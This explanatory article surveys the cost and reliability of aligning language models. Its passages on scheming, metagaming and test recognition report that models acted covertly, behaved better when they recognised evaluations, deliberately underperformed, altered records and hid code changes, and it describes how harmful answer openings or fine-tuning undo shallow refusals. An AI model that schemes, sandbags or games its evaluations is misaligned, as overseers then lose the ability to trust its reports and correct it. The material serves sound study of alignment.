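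The researchers tested the models on 4,174 questions that each describe a situation and offer an aligned and a misaligned action. They had generated documents about similar situations for 2,671 of the questions, but not for the other 1,503, which were based on a textbook.

| Training data | Misaligned choices, matching documents | Misaligned choices, no matching documents |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
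| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AIs added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AIs added | 9% | 6% |

The improvement on questions without matching documents is the more important result, because it shows that the models did more than memorise the right answers. The dataset was large, though, with an average of about 2,800 documents, or 2 million tokens, for each of the 2,671 situations it covered, and nobody knows how many of the documents were necessary.

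The effect also persisted after both models received identical post-training. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the ordinary model chose the misaligned action 34 per cent of the time, compared with 9 per cent for the model trained on the aligned documents.

Most of the benefit required only about a tenth of the documents. After post-training, the model that had seen the documents throughout pretraining chose the misaligned action 13.2 per cent of the time, compared with 15.2 per cent for a model that saw only 500 million tokens of them in a short extra stage at the end. A developer can therefore treat an existing base model instead of pretraining a new one. One full pretraining run took about 20,000 hours of processor time.

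These percentages are not comparable with Anthropic's because choosing between two written options is much easier than resisting temptation over a long task. The models were too small for a realistic agentic test. Random guessing would select the misaligned action half of the time, so the ordinary model's 45 per cent does not show a clear preference. The documents did not help prevent emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model misbehave broadly.

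OpenAI ran a partial replication on a more capable model, similar in size to its o4-mini reasoning model. The researchers trained it on about 340 million tokens from the same collection, then on mathematics, coding and other reasoning tasks, with no safety training. On the original multiple-choice questions, the documents had the expected effect, though a smaller one. On agentic tests for behavior such as cheating on impossible programming tasks and secretly breaking rules, models trained on good examples, bad examples or neither did not differ significantly on average.

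On several chat tests, documents about badly behaved AIs improved the model's conduct about as much as documents about well-behaved ones. The researchers suggest that either kind may simply make alignment more prominent to the model. If so, how the AIs in the documents behave matters less than the fact that the documents are about alignment, and *Alignment Pretraining* may overstate how much a model learns from good examples. OpenAI's result shows that an estimate of the data needed based on multiple-choice questions does not transfer to agents. It does not rule out Anthropic's approach, because Anthropic used different documents and added further alignment training.

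Researchers also disagree about when to add the material. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) used a model to write short first-person reflections on about 10 per cent of the documents in a 500-billion-token dataset, assessing each document by the values in a constitution. They trained one 3-billion-parameter model on these 2.7 billion tokens of reflections from the start of pretraining, and another on the same reflections only at the end.

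Both models were better than models without the reflections at resisting attempts to make them comply with harmful requests, and the late model resisted better than the early one. But only early exposure improved the model's choices in moral dilemmas unlike the training data. The early model's advantage over the late one on risky choices grew from about 4 percentage points in a smaller experiment, with 1.7 billion parameters and 100 billion tokens, to 19 in the larger one. The benefit shrank when the fine-tuning data contained ordinary answers instead of answers written in the same character as the reflections.

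This conflicts with the finding that documents work almost as well when added late. The difference could be due to the reflections, which are in the assistant's own voice, or to the tests. If Minder and colleagues are right, developers can still add refusals to a finished base model with little data, but not good conduct in unfamiliar situations, and a developer who wants to revise the specification may have to repeat pretraining. The experiments used small models, so it is too early to say how this applies to the largest ones.

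### Costs that token counts leave out

These methods use computation to write the training text as well as to train on it. Anthropic used Claude at every step of making its advice dataset. Claude wrote at least 6 million tokens to produce the 3 million in the final set, because it wrote both the requests and the answers at least twice. It also had to read passages of the constitution and the drafts. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, the writing model produced 2.7 billion tokens of reflections on documents that contained about 55 billion tokens, and it had to read part of every document.

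The writing model must also be well aligned already. Kutasov and colleagues chose Claude Sonnet 4 over the larger Claude Opus 4 because Opus was more prone to the misconduct they were trying to remove. The figure of 3 million tokens therefore excludes the cost of training a model whose ethical judgement is good enough to copy, at least when given the constitution. A developer without such a model would need people to write or correct the answers. Google DeepMind advises teams with small budgets to save their best models for criticising and rewriting, which is consistent with Anthropic's finding that the final rewrite mattered most.

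People still have to write the specification, and its wording affects the result. Li and colleagues compared three versions with the same five rules. Given only the bare rules, Qwen2.5 reinterpreted them to justify a harmful action in 20 per cent of cases. Adding detailed sub-rules reduced this to 12 per cent, and adding explanations of the values behind the rules reduced it to 2 per cent. All three versions used the same number of training tokens, so the improvement came entirely from better text.

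Discarded datasets are probably the largest omission. Before arriving at the advice data, Kutasov and colleagues tried at least eight sets of instructions for generating responses to test-like scenarios. If each set produced about 30 million tokens, that search alone used about 240 million, or 80 times the size of the dataset that worked best. They describe trying many versions of a dataset as one of the most important parts of the work.

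Google DeepMind's team worked full-time on midtraining for many weeks without a positive result, and often found that it severely damaged the model's abilities. Starting from a pretrained model instead of a post-trained one seemed to help, as did a fuller specification that explained how to balance competing traits. Even then, midtraining improved results on only most of the four tests, while the simpler chat data improved results on all four.

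Some of the team's failures came from patterns that could not be seen in any single example. To teach the model to check what users wanted, the team generated conversations in which it asked for clarification. Each conversation was reasonable, but the trained model asked for clarification even when a user asked what 1 + 1 is. The team eventually built a separate system to search each dataset for overused patterns before training. In other experiments, the model lost the ability to use software tools because the new data contained no examples with tools. Such a model can appear to be refusing to misuse its tools when it is actually unable to use them.

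Someone also has to build and maintain the tests, and replace any that the developer trains on. Two sets of advice that differ only in the final rewrite might look equally sensible to a reader. Anthropic needed honeypots unlike either set to find that training on one left a misalignment rate of 19 per cent and training on the other about 1 per cent.

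## The cost of reliability

Training on ethical reasoning reduced Claude Sonnet 4's misalignment rate, the share of test runs in which it acted harmfully, to about 1 per cent. At that rate, a developer whose model faced a million similar situations would still expect about 10,000 harmful acts. To expect only one, the developer would need a rate of one in a million. Nobody has measured how much training that takes, but the results of Kutasov and colleagues can illustrate how fast the amount might grow as the target rate falls.

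### Extrapolating from two points

The rate was about 3 per cent after 29 million tokens of test-like scenarios and about 1 per cent after 85 million. Suppose it follows a power law, where D is the number of training tokens and a and b are constants:

rate(D) = a × D^(−b)

Between the two points, the data grew 2.93-fold and the rate fell to a third, so b = ln 3 / ln 2.93, or about 1.02. The rate is therefore roughly inversely proportional to the amount of data. Cutting the rate from 1 per cent to one in a million means dividing it by 10,000. If b is exactly 1, this takes 10,000 times as much data, or 0.85 trillion tokens. If b is 1.02, it takes about 8,200 times as much, or 0.7 trillion.

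Either figure is more than twice the amount of text OpenAI used to pretrain GPT-3. The transcripts averaged about 3,000 tokens, so the developer would need more than 230 million of them. About 90 per cent of the expense would go on the last step, reducing the failure rate from one in 100,000 to one in a million.

Two points cannot support such a forecast, because many curves pass through them. The points are also uncertain, since "about 3 per cent" could mean anything from 2.5 to 3.5, and "about 1 per cent" anything from 0.5 to 1.5. The table shows how much the forecast depends on the choice of curve and the exact values of the points.

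| Assumed curve | Rates at 29 and 85 million tokens | Tokens needed for one failure in a million |
|---|---|---|
| Power law | 3% and 1% | 0.7 trillion |
| Power law | 2.5% and 1.5% | 53,000 trillion |
| Power law | 3.5% and 0.5% | 0.009 trillion |
| Exponential decline | 3% and 1% | 0.0006 trillion |
| Any curve that levels off at 0.1% | 3% and 1% | No amount is enough |

Rounding alone changes the power-law estimate by a factor of more than five million. The rate before training, 22 per cent, is a weak check on the exponential curve. An exponential curve that falls from 22 per cent to 3 per cent over the first 29 million tokens reaches about 0.06 per cent at 85 million, well below the 1 per cent that Kutasov and colleagues measured. Returns to extra data had therefore already begun to diminish. A power law cannot hold from the start either, because it gives an infinite rate at zero data.

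Reliability could be harder to reach than the power law suggests, for several reasons. A model that writes scenarios from the same instructions will eventually repeat itself, so the model being trained will learn less from later tokens than from earlier ones. The last failures may also come from kinds of situation missing from the data, and more of the same data would not remove those. Mistakes in the data also matter more as the target failure rate falls. If the judge that filters the transcripts misses one bad response in 10,000, the developer may be training the model to misbehave more often than the target allows.

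Different training data could reduce the number of tokens needed. Three million tokens of advice to users worked as well as 85 million tokens of test-like scenarios. If the failure rate then continued to fall at the same pace, reaching one failure in a million would take 25 to 30 billion tokens. Developers can also combine methods, and Kutasov and colleagues report that the gains from documents, advice and reinforcement learning add to one another. When safeguards fail independently, their failure rates multiply, while the resources they require only add up. Four safeguards that each stop nine failures in ten would together reduce the rate 10,000-fold. In practice, though, a situation that defeats one safeguard may well defeat the others too.

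The cost also depends on the range of situations in the target. The 1 per cent is an average across three honeypots, so the rate could be 3 per cent in one and zero in the other two. The definition of C requires the reliability target to hold in every situation, so the worst honeypot determines the cost. How much the cost rises as situations are added depends on how well training transfers between them. Covering a thousand kinds of situation would take 85 billion tokens if each kind needed its own 85 million, but only 85 million in total if training transferred perfectly.

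### What a measured zero means

Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0 per cent on Anthropic's agentic misalignment tests. Kutasov and colleagues caution that this score on the current tests does not guarantee safety in every situation.

Even in the situations tested, a model that never fails may have a failure rate above zero. If it fails with probability p in each run, and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in n runs is (1 − p)^n. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of p that makes this chance 5 per cent:

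(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the bound is about 3/n.

After 300 runs without a failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as 1 per cent. To support a claim of at most one failure in a million runs, a developer needs 3 million runs without a failure, or about 4.7 million if one run fails. At 42,400 tokens per run, the average length of the records in *LIMI*, 3 million runs would use about 127 billion tokens. Making the same claim separately for each of 1,000 situations would take 3 billion runs. Testing could therefore cost more than the training it is meant to check.

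The runs also have to be independent samples from the scenarios the claim covers. A thousand runs of one scenario give a tight bound for that scenario and almost no information about any other.

The bound also does not apply to situations outside the range from which the developer drew the tests. After the progress on blackmail, Anthropic published a follow-up study that looked for misconduct in a broad range of simulated workplaces. Agents in the study altered records, hid a change to code, mislabelled a transcript and coached a human to act for them. Repeating the blackmail test any number of times would not have revealed these failures.

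### Forecasting failures too rare to observe

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, try to avoid the need for millions of tests. They point out that a typical evaluation uses hundreds or thousands of queries, while models in use answer billions a day. Their method measures how likely each query is to produce a harmful answer, even if the model has not yet given one. They then extrapolate from the most dangerous queries, because a few queries often account for most of the risk.

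Let Q(n) be the probability of harm that only one query in n exceeds. Jones and colleagues assume that −ln Q(n) follows a power law in n, so each tenfold increase in n multiplies −ln Q(n) by the same factor. Suppose that tests give Q(100) = 0.1 per cent and Q(1,000) = 1 per cent. Then −ln Q falls from 6.9 to 4.6, which is two thirds of its earlier value. Multiplying by two thirds twice more gives 3.1 and 2.0, so Q(10,000) is about 4.6 per cent and Q(100,000) about 13 per cent. A developer who had tested only 1,000 queries could therefore predict that wider use would include queries much more likely to cause harm than those tested.

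The researchers tested the method on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true risk in 86 per cent of cases. Across all their settings, this fell to 72 per cent, and the forecast was too low about a third of the time. This is good enough to warn a developer of a problem, but not to certify a rate of one in a million. The method also assumes that the test queries come from the same distribution as those in real use, so it doesn't cover situations that nobody thought to test.

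### Training against scheming

A scheming model behaves well in public while pursuing a different goal. In 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, tried to reduce scheming with deliberative alignment. According to Digital Watch's *Researchers for OpenAI and Apollo find scheming behaviour in frontier AI models*, they trained models to read and reason about a written anti-scheming specification before acting, so that the models would behave well because of its principles rather than to avoid detection.

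The training cut the rate of covert actions on out-of-distribution tests about thirtyfold, from 13 to 0.4 per cent for OpenAI's o3 model and from 8.7 to 0.3 per cent for the smaller o4-mini. Rare but serious failures remained, and o3's new rate of one run in 250 was still 4,000 times the target of one in a million.

The result is harder to interpret because the models also became more aware that they were being evaluated. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) cites experiments from the original study in which models took fewer covert actions when they reasoned that they were being tested. Part of the improvement may therefore come from recognising tests.

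If training had only made o3 better at recognising tests, and o3 never acted covertly in tests it recognised, it would have to recognise about 97 per cent of the tests it previously failed to recognise for its rate of covert action to fall from 13 to 0.4 per cent. That is a lot, so training probably improved its behaviour as well. But the true rate could easily be higher than the measured one. If the trained model recognised half of the tests and behaved perfectly in those, its rate in the other half would be 0.8 per cent, twice the published figure.

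Counting how often a model mentions being tested may not show whether awareness of testing affects its behaviour. The same 2026 paper describes the evidence on that effect as mixed, and cites work in which researchers fine-tuned models on synthetic documents about how evaluations are designed. The models then scored as safer without mentioning that they were being tested. Developers who use synthetic documents to teach good conduct would need to check that the documents do not also teach models to recognise tests.

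In a follow-up that OpenAI published in March 2026, *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, Schoen and Nitishinskaya looked for the source of this reasoning. They define metagaming as reasoning about how a task is graded, rewarded or monitored when this is not part of the scenario. During o3's reinforcement learning for capability, before any safety training, the share of alignment tests in which the model said it was being tested for alignment rose from 2 to 20.6 per cent. Longer reasoning does not fully explain the increase, because in one test metagaming became steadily more common while the reasoning stayed about the same length.

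Later training did not reliably remove metagaming. In a comparison separate from the anti-scheming experiment, the researchers compared o3 at the end of a stretch of capability training with the version OpenAI released. In a test that tempts the model to falsify a log, misconduct fell from 95.2 to 0.7 per cent and metagaming from 54.9 to 2.7 per cent. The researchers cannot yet tell whether the model had acquired better motives or stopped putting its metagaming into words. In another test, where a high score would cause the developer to withhold the model, deliberate underperformance rose from 1.7 to 10.8 per cent, and metagaming more than doubled.

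Other work suggests that this problem will not go away by itself. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) found that metagaming increased across successive versions of o3. In *Training Natural Schemers*, Mitrani Hadida, Jaworski and colleagues (2026) trained a purpose-built model only on monitored runs, so the reward was the same whether the model always obeyed or obeyed only when monitored. They found that the gap between its monitored and unmonitored obedience widened.

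A developer cannot simply train the metagaming away. Schoen and Nitishinskaya warn that penalising a model for such reasoning may teach it to avoid detection. To make a credible claim of high reliability, the developer therefore needs tests that the model cannot tell from real use, or some other way to find out whether it has recognised a test. A count of training tokens does not include the work of developing either.

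### Refusals that are only a few tokens deep

Cheap training can also leave a model with good behaviour that is easy to disrupt. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) compared two small aligned models, from Meta's Llama 2 and Google's Gemma families, with their base models. At each position in a set of harmful answers, they measured how much each aligned model's predictions differed from its base model's. The difference was large for the first few tokens and much smaller after that. Lin and colleagues had found a similar pattern in ordinary answers.

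Much of a refusal's effect comes from its opening words. The aligned Llama 2 model began 96 per cent of its replies to harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". Making the base model start its replies with "I apologize, but I cannot" cut its rate of harmful answers from 68.6 to 2.1 per cent without any further training.

Ordinary safety training does little to teach a model to stop once it has begun a harmful answer. The example responses people write do not begin with harmful instructions and then turn into refusals. In RLHF, a model that always opens with a refusal is never penalized for what it would have written after a harmful opening. The chance of a complete harmful answer is the chance of a harmful opening multiplied by the chance of continuing after one, and ordinary training reduces only the first. A model can therefore have a very low measured rate of harmful answers and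 still have nothing to stop it from completing one when something unusual changes how its reply begins.

Qi and colleagues tested a remedy that trains the model to recover from a harmful opening. They wrote 256 examples in which a reply starts harmfully and then turns into a refusal, and mixed them with ordinary requests to preserve the model's other abilities. When the first 40 tokens of a reply were harmful, the Llama 2 model continued to a harmful answer in 57 per cent of cases before this training and 4.5 per cent afterwards. If a harmful opening occurred once in 1,000 replies, the training would reduce complete harmful answers from about one in 1,750 replies to one in 22,000. The model's win rate against an older OpenAI model on ordinary requests fell only from 51.8 to 49.5 per cent.

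Their other remedy protects the model when a customer fine-tunes it for a new purpose. It restricts how much this training can change the model's predictions, but only for the first five tokens of a reply. After ordinary fine-tuning on summarising conversations, the Llama 2 model gave harmful answers to 23.4 per cent of harmful requests. With the restriction, the figure was 3.2 per cent, and the quality of its summaries fell only from 51.7 to 50.1 on a standard measure. Accuracy in mathematics fell further, from 41.7 to 37.4 per cent. The Gemma model's scores did not fall on either task.

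Later researchers have tried to extend safety training through the whole reply. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compared a staged form of preference training with the standard one. On average across three models, the staged form suppressed unsafe text 2.7 times as strongly between the 20th and 100th tokens. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found that a model's internal state often shows that a reply is harmful while the model is still writing it. The researchers stopped partway through a reply and inserted the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn. The model's internal state at that point separated harmful replies from harmless ones, more clearly as the reply grew longer. A developer could improve reliability by using this signal to stop harmful replies, which would require extra computation at each use instead of more training data.

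### Reversion towards pretraining

Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, offer a more general explanation of why alignment is fragile. They treat a language model as a compressed version of all its training data. In their theory, further training on a small new dataset worsens the model's fit to each earlier dataset in inverse proportion to that dataset's size. They compare this to two springs joined end to end, where the softer spring stretches further under the same force. Pretraining of the Olmo 3 family used about 130 times as many tokens as post-training, so by this theory, further training would disturb what the models learned in post-training about 130 times as much as what they learned in pretraining.

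One study used film reviews to test whether models return to their earlier behaviour. It trained models on between 1,000 and 10,000 positive reviews, then on between 100 and 2,000 negative ones. The models trained on the largest number of positive reviews started with the best scores, but their scores also dropped fastest before levelling off. In further experiments, the initial drop was faster for larger models and for those with more pretraining. Other researchers have shown that safety training can also be undone with less data than it took to install.

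The model trained on 10,000 positive film reviews lost the effect of that training faster than the one trained on 1,000, which is hard to reconcile with the theory that larger datasets are harder to disturb. Ji and colleagues explain this by saying that the more heavily trained model has moved further from its pretrained state. If so, extra alignment data can improve a model's score without making the improvement last. The evidence comes from small models, though, and the comparison across sizes covered only 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. Ji and colleagues did not test the effect throughout pretraining and alignment because of the cost.

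Their remedies are less developed than those of Qi and colleagues. They suggest removing harmful material from the pretraining data, which they consider effective but not cost-effective, and call for alignment methods that change more than a model's surface behaviour. Adding aligned documents during pretraining, as in *Alignment Pretraining*, might also help, since it makes the aligned dataset larger. The benefits of Kutasov and colleagues' documents survived reinforcement learning, but that training rewarded harmless behaviour, so they might not survive training for other purposes. A developer who wants alignment to last through such training has to test it again after each stage and pay for any repairs.

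## Compute, human labels and working time

A developer who aligns a model pays for labels, processors and staff, and has to wait for the result. Leike calls the expense the development tax and the delay the time-to-deployment tax. Developers have published many figures for both, but hardly any for alignment alone.

### What InstructGPT cost

InstructGPT (2022) is an old model, but its developers reported both its labels and its compute. Training the largest version took about 65 petaflop/s-days, or 1.8 per cent of the compute OpenAI used to pretrain GPT-3. This figure includes some further training on pretraining text, meant to limit declines on standard benchmarks, but covers only one run of each stage. Ouyang and colleagues put the total cost of data and compute, including experimental runs, at "a fraction" of GPT-3's training cost.

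Contractors ranked between four and nine outputs for each of 33,000 prompts. Ranking K outputs settles K(K − 1)/2 pairs, so each ranking gave between 6 and 36 comparisons, and the whole set gave between about 200,000 and 1.2 million. To save money, the team had most comparisons labelled by only one contractor each, although contractors agreed with one another just 73 per cent of the time.

This cost went mainly toward making the model follow instructions. During training, the contractors prioritized helpfulness to the user over avoiding harm, and the finished model usually followed harmful instructions too. Making it refuse them would have added to the cost.

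Leike, who helped to lead the team, made a "pretty rough" guess in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* that developing InstructGPT cost 5 to 20 per cent as much as developing GPT-3. If so, training compute was probably a minor part of the expense, and most of the money went on researchers, contractors and software. Leike thought most of this cost did not depend on the model's size. On that assumption, the same work on a model that cost ten times as much to develop would add 0.5 to 2 per cent to its cost. He expected companies to spend more than this in practice, because an expensive model justifies a larger alignment team.

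Leike reported that aligning GPT-3 took about nine months and that OpenAI could later produce "a pretty good model" within three. The steps run in sequence, from collecting prompts and demonstrations to the final human evaluations, and most need some repetition and debugging. The team saved time by reusing data and code. Leike warned against extrapolating from this because the same techniques will at some point fail to align more capable models, and the tools for AI-assisted evaluation were still in development when he wrote.

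### Human labels after InstructGPT

*Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) describes a much larger labelling effort at Meta. The team began with public instruction data, but got better results when they set aside millions of outside examples and used a smaller number from their own contractors. They stopped after collecting 27,540 demonstrations. When they compared 180 of these with the fine-tuned model's answers, the model had often done as well as the contractors, so they moved most of the labelling budget to comparisons.

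Meta collected 1,418,091 comparisons for Llama 2. For each one, a contractor wrote a prompt, chose the better of two responses and recorded how much better it was. This is 43 times the number of prompts ranked for InstructGPT, but only 1.2 to 7 times the number of pairs, because InstructGPT's labelers ranked four to nine responses to each prompt.

The team collected comparisons in weekly batches because older ones went out of date. A reward model learns to judge the kind of answer it was trained on, and its accuracy can fall quickly once the chat model starts to write differently. Each of the five versions of the chat model therefore needed fresh comparisons of the latest outputs. The reward model was still improving with more data at the end, so further labels would have been useful.

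If each comparison took five minutes, labeling the set would have taken about 118,000 hours, or 59 years of full-time work. At $20 an hour, that would cost roughly $2.4 million. Pretraining the largest Llama 2 model took 1.72 million processor-hours, which would cost $3.4 million at $2 an hour. The five minutes and both hourly rates are assumptions, not figures from Meta. Under these assumptions, the labels cost about 70% as much as pretraining, and a comparison based only on compute would leave that cost out.

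The preference labels for Llama 3 probably took longer to produce than those for Llama 2. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta ran six rounds of post-training and collected new human preferences in each. Prompts and responses were longer on average than for Llama 2, which the developers take as a sign of more complex tasks. For some prompts, contractors also edited the response they had chosen, which produced a ranking of three responses. Two datasets with the same number of labels can therefore take very different amounts of work to produce.

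### Compute that developers have disclosed

Developers usually report compute in GPU-hours (one graphics processor running for one hour). *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives 5,000 GPU-hours for post-training, out of a total of 2.788 million. Those 5,000 hours come to about $10,000 at the report's assumed price of $2 per GPU-hour. Ettinger and colleagues, using the same rate, give a total cost of $2.75 million for Olmo 3's 32-billion-parameter reasoning model. The nine days of post-training would account for about $440,000 of this if the whole cluster was in use.

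Two recent reports cover smaller projects. *EngGPT2* (2026) reports that post-training used about 4,000 of 250,000 GPU-hours. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) lists 17,205 GPU-hours for supervised fine-tuning and 763 for reinforcement learning, out of about 53,200.

| Model | Post-training, GPU-hours | Total, GPU-hours | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 5,000 | 2,788,000 | 0.2% |
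| Olmo 3 Think 32B | up to 221,000 | 1,376,000 | up to 16% |
| EngGPT2 | 4,000 | 250,000 | 1.6% |
| Indic-first model | 18,000 | 53,200 | 34% |

The shares differ by a factor of nearly 200, largely because the developers counted different things. DeepSeek-V3 learned some of its reasoning from DeepSeek's R1 models, and the 5,000 hours do not include training those models. The Indic-first model started from an already pretrained model, so its total leaves out pretraining, the largest expense, and makes post-training look large. Its developers also excluded tests, discarded runs and retries, whereas the Olmo figure includes repeated runs.

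The share also depends on whether compute is measured in processor time or arithmetic operations. EngGPT2's post-training took 1.6 per cent of the GPU-hours but 0.6 per cent of the operations, because the processors ran at well below a tenth of their capacity. Post-training involves a lot of text generation and small batches, which leave processors idle. InstructGPT's 1.8 per cent is a share of operations, so its share of processor time may have been higher.

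A developer may also stop because the money has run out. *Tulu 3* (2024), an open post-training recipe, required 256 GPUs for its largest model, which has 405 billion parameters. The team ended reinforcement learning early for lack of compute and thought more of it might have improved the model. Their budget determined how much they spent, so their spending doesn't measure the cost of reaching a target.

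The companies with the most capable models rarely publish a comparable breakdown, so outsiders have to estimate from what they disclose. *Achieving Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Reasoning via Simple and Unified Scaling* (2026) adds up the published categories for Nemotron-Cascade 2, another open model, and estimates that it had about 26.6 million fine-tuning examples, roughly a thousand times the number of demonstrations for Llama 2. The Nemotron examples include mathematics, proofs, code, science and software engineering, as well as chat and instruction following.

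### Which part of the bill is for alignment

Post-training now does much more than align a model, and most of its growth seems to come from training for capability. After fine-tuning, Nemotron-Cascade 2 went through stages for instruction following, long documents, code and software engineering, among others, and only one stage was RLHF. Counting all of this as the cost of alignment would make alignment look far more expensive than it was in 2022.

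Reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics, can take most of the compute. *CantoneseLLM v2* (2026) adapted two models to Cantonese and spent 1,697 GPU-hours on this kind of training, compared with 327 on continued pretraining, supervised fine-tuning and preference training combined. Failed attempts used another 775. Checking the answers took almost no time, but generating them took about 87 per cent of each training step for the larger model. Its answers averaged 3,700 tokens, but a few ran to the limit of 16,384, and the other processors had to wait for them.

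If all of that training counted as alignment, the successful runs would have used 2,024 GPU-hours. Without the checkable tasks, the total is at most 327 GPU-hours, which still includes continued pretraining. The open recipes have the same problem. After releasing Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues continued its reinforcement learning for another 21 days on 224 GPUs, or about 113,000 GPU-hours. The extra training produced a stronger reasoning model, but it would be strange to say that the original had become harder to align.

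The calculation is simpler for Llama 2 because Meta kept helpfulness and safety data separate. In one experiment, Touvron and colleagues trained models on about 900,000 helpfulness samples and varied the amount of safety data from none to about 100,000 samples. Suppose the full run, with all million samples, cost $100,000 and every sample cost the same. Alignment would then cost about $10,000 if "aligned" means only safe, and $100,000 if it means both helpful and safe.

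| Meaning of "aligned" | Samples counted | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Follows instructions and refuses harmful requests | 1,000,000 | $100,000 |
| Refuses harmful requests | 100,000 | $10,000 |
| Does not pursue unintended goals | 0 | $0 |

The last row is zero because the safety data covered criminal activity, hateful or harmful content, and unqualified advice. None of these categories concerns a model that acts against its developer's wishes for reasons of its own. Nobody tried to prevent that behavior, so the zero doesn't show that preventing it takes no work.

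After choosing a meaning, a developer still has to decide how to count shared costs. The 100,000 safety samples are the incremental cost of refusal, meaning what refusal adds once the developer has decided to build a helpful assistant. This is the alignment tax measured against a helpfulness-only model. A developer with no assistant to start from would also need most of the other 900,000 samples to get a model that refuses harmful requests but answers ordinary ones.

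The cost of aligning a model can still overstate the difficulty of alignment, because some safety training repairs damage from other training. For instance, fine-tuning a small Llama 2 model on LIMA's examples made its answers to harmful requests less safe. If a developer then pays to undo the damage, part of that payment is arguably a cost of making the model helpful. Capability training can also make a model reason about how its developers are testing it, as happened with o3, and part of the cost of correcting this is arguably a cost of making the model more capable.

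At least one developer reports the compute for an alignment stage separately. *Thomson* (2026) describes a model built by further training an existing one. It lists 210 GPU-hours for a stage called "value re-alignment", about 0.2 per cent of the 87,842 used for the large model's main training. The 210 GPU-hours cover only that stage's compute, not the work of deciding which values to instil and testing whether the model had adopted them.

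For most models, total post-training compute is therefore best treated as an upper limit on the compute used for alignment after pretraining. It gives little indication of how much lower the true figure is. It also excludes all staff time and any earlier alignment work, such as adding documents about well-behaved AIs to the pretraining data.

### How AI feedback replaced human labels

Developers could replace human labels more easily than any other part of the cost. Anthropic's Constitutional AI, introduced in 2022, removed these labels from training for harmlessness. A model answered harmful requests, then criticised and revised its answers according to written principles, and the developers trained it on the revisions. A model then chose between pairs of answers according to the principles, and these choices replaced contractors' rankings. People still supplied the comparisons for helpfulness.

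With rule-based rewards, which OpenAI described in 2024, a model checks whether short statements about each answer are true, for example that a refusal includes a brief apology or that it judges the user. A formula combines the results into a score, which the developer adds to the ordinary reward. When the developer changes its policy, staff can edit the rules instead of paying contractors to label thousands of answers again.

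OpenAI introduced deliberative alignment later the same year and went on to use it against scheming. This method also removes the need for human-written answers. A model receives the relevant part of a specification and reasons about it before answering a request. A second model, which also has the specification, selects the good examples. The developer then deletes the specification from the prompts and trains the model on these examples, so that it learns to recall the rules without being shown them. During reinforcement learning, the second model judges the answers.

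AI judges are fast, but they need hardware to run on. Thomson's developers reserved 32 GPUs for judge models throughout each stage of reinforcement learning. *Safety Mid-Training* (2026) reports that generating and filtering safety data for small Qwen3 models took 3 to 5 days per model size on a single workstation. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 writing the data, it took 1 to 2 days because of limits on how quickly the researchers could send requests. A supervised fine-tuning run on the 4-billion-parameter model then took about an hour and a half. Preparing the data therefore took far longer than fine-tuning on it, though these experiments used small models and are not directly comparable with Leike's three months.

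There is some evidence that AI judges are about as good as ordinary contractors. *TaP* (2025) found that people agreed with each other on nearly 80 per cent of comparisons, and that people and models agreed at a similar rate, reaching 90 per cent in the best case. Models agreed with other models more than 90 per cent of the time. This high agreement can be a drawback, because asking several models won't correct a mistake they share and will make it look more certain. When human labellers make different mistakes, a developer can average them out by asking several people.

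Some of the human work has moved from labelling to writing instructions for the labeller. In *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), AI judges received nearly the same guidelines as the human annotators, and up to eight example comparisons from a trusted set. People still had to write the guidelines, just as they have to write specifications, design tests and look for unintended side effects. This work grows with the number of distinct problems rather than the number of examples, so a count of labels doesn't measure it.

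### Automating the research

Finding a training method that works has so far taken researchers' time. Anthropic, for example, discarded many datasets before arriving at its advice data. It has begun to automate this work too. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) introduced an agent that reduces known safety failures with little human involvement, and Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) used models for research on scalable oversight.

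A larger study followed in August 2026. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, gave teams of five agents, all running on Claude Opus 4.8, one alignment failure at a time. There were ten:

- sycophancy, or giving in to a user's mistaken belief;
- compliance with jailbreaks, which are disguised harmful requests;
- prompt injection, in which a model obeys instructions hidden in the data it is processing;
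- power seeking;
- deception;
- hallucination, or making claims that a source does not support;
- social bias;
- privacy violation;
- reward hacking, or exploiting a measure of success instead of doing the task;
- concealing uncertainty.

Each agent worked for up to 48 hours. It read the literature, proposed a training method, applied it to a small open model for about 30 minutes on one GPU, saw the score and tried again. The agents shared their results. They could not copy answers from a stronger model or train on benchmark questions, and a method failed if it clearly reduced the model's scores in mathematics, general knowledge or instruction following.

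The score for each benchmark was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

closed = (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

A model that improved from 40 to 70 per cent had closed half of the gap to 100. The agents had to maximise the geometric mean of the share of the gap closed across three to five benchmarks for the same failure. A method that closed 80 per cent of the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third would have an ordinary average of 53 per cent but a geometric mean of zero, so the agents could not succeed by concentrating on the easy tests.

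The agents found methods that reduced all ten failures. The improvements carried over to a benchmark the agents had never seen and to models up to 4.7 times larger. They also mostly held in Petri, an automated audit in which another model tries to provoke misconduct from the target in conversation.

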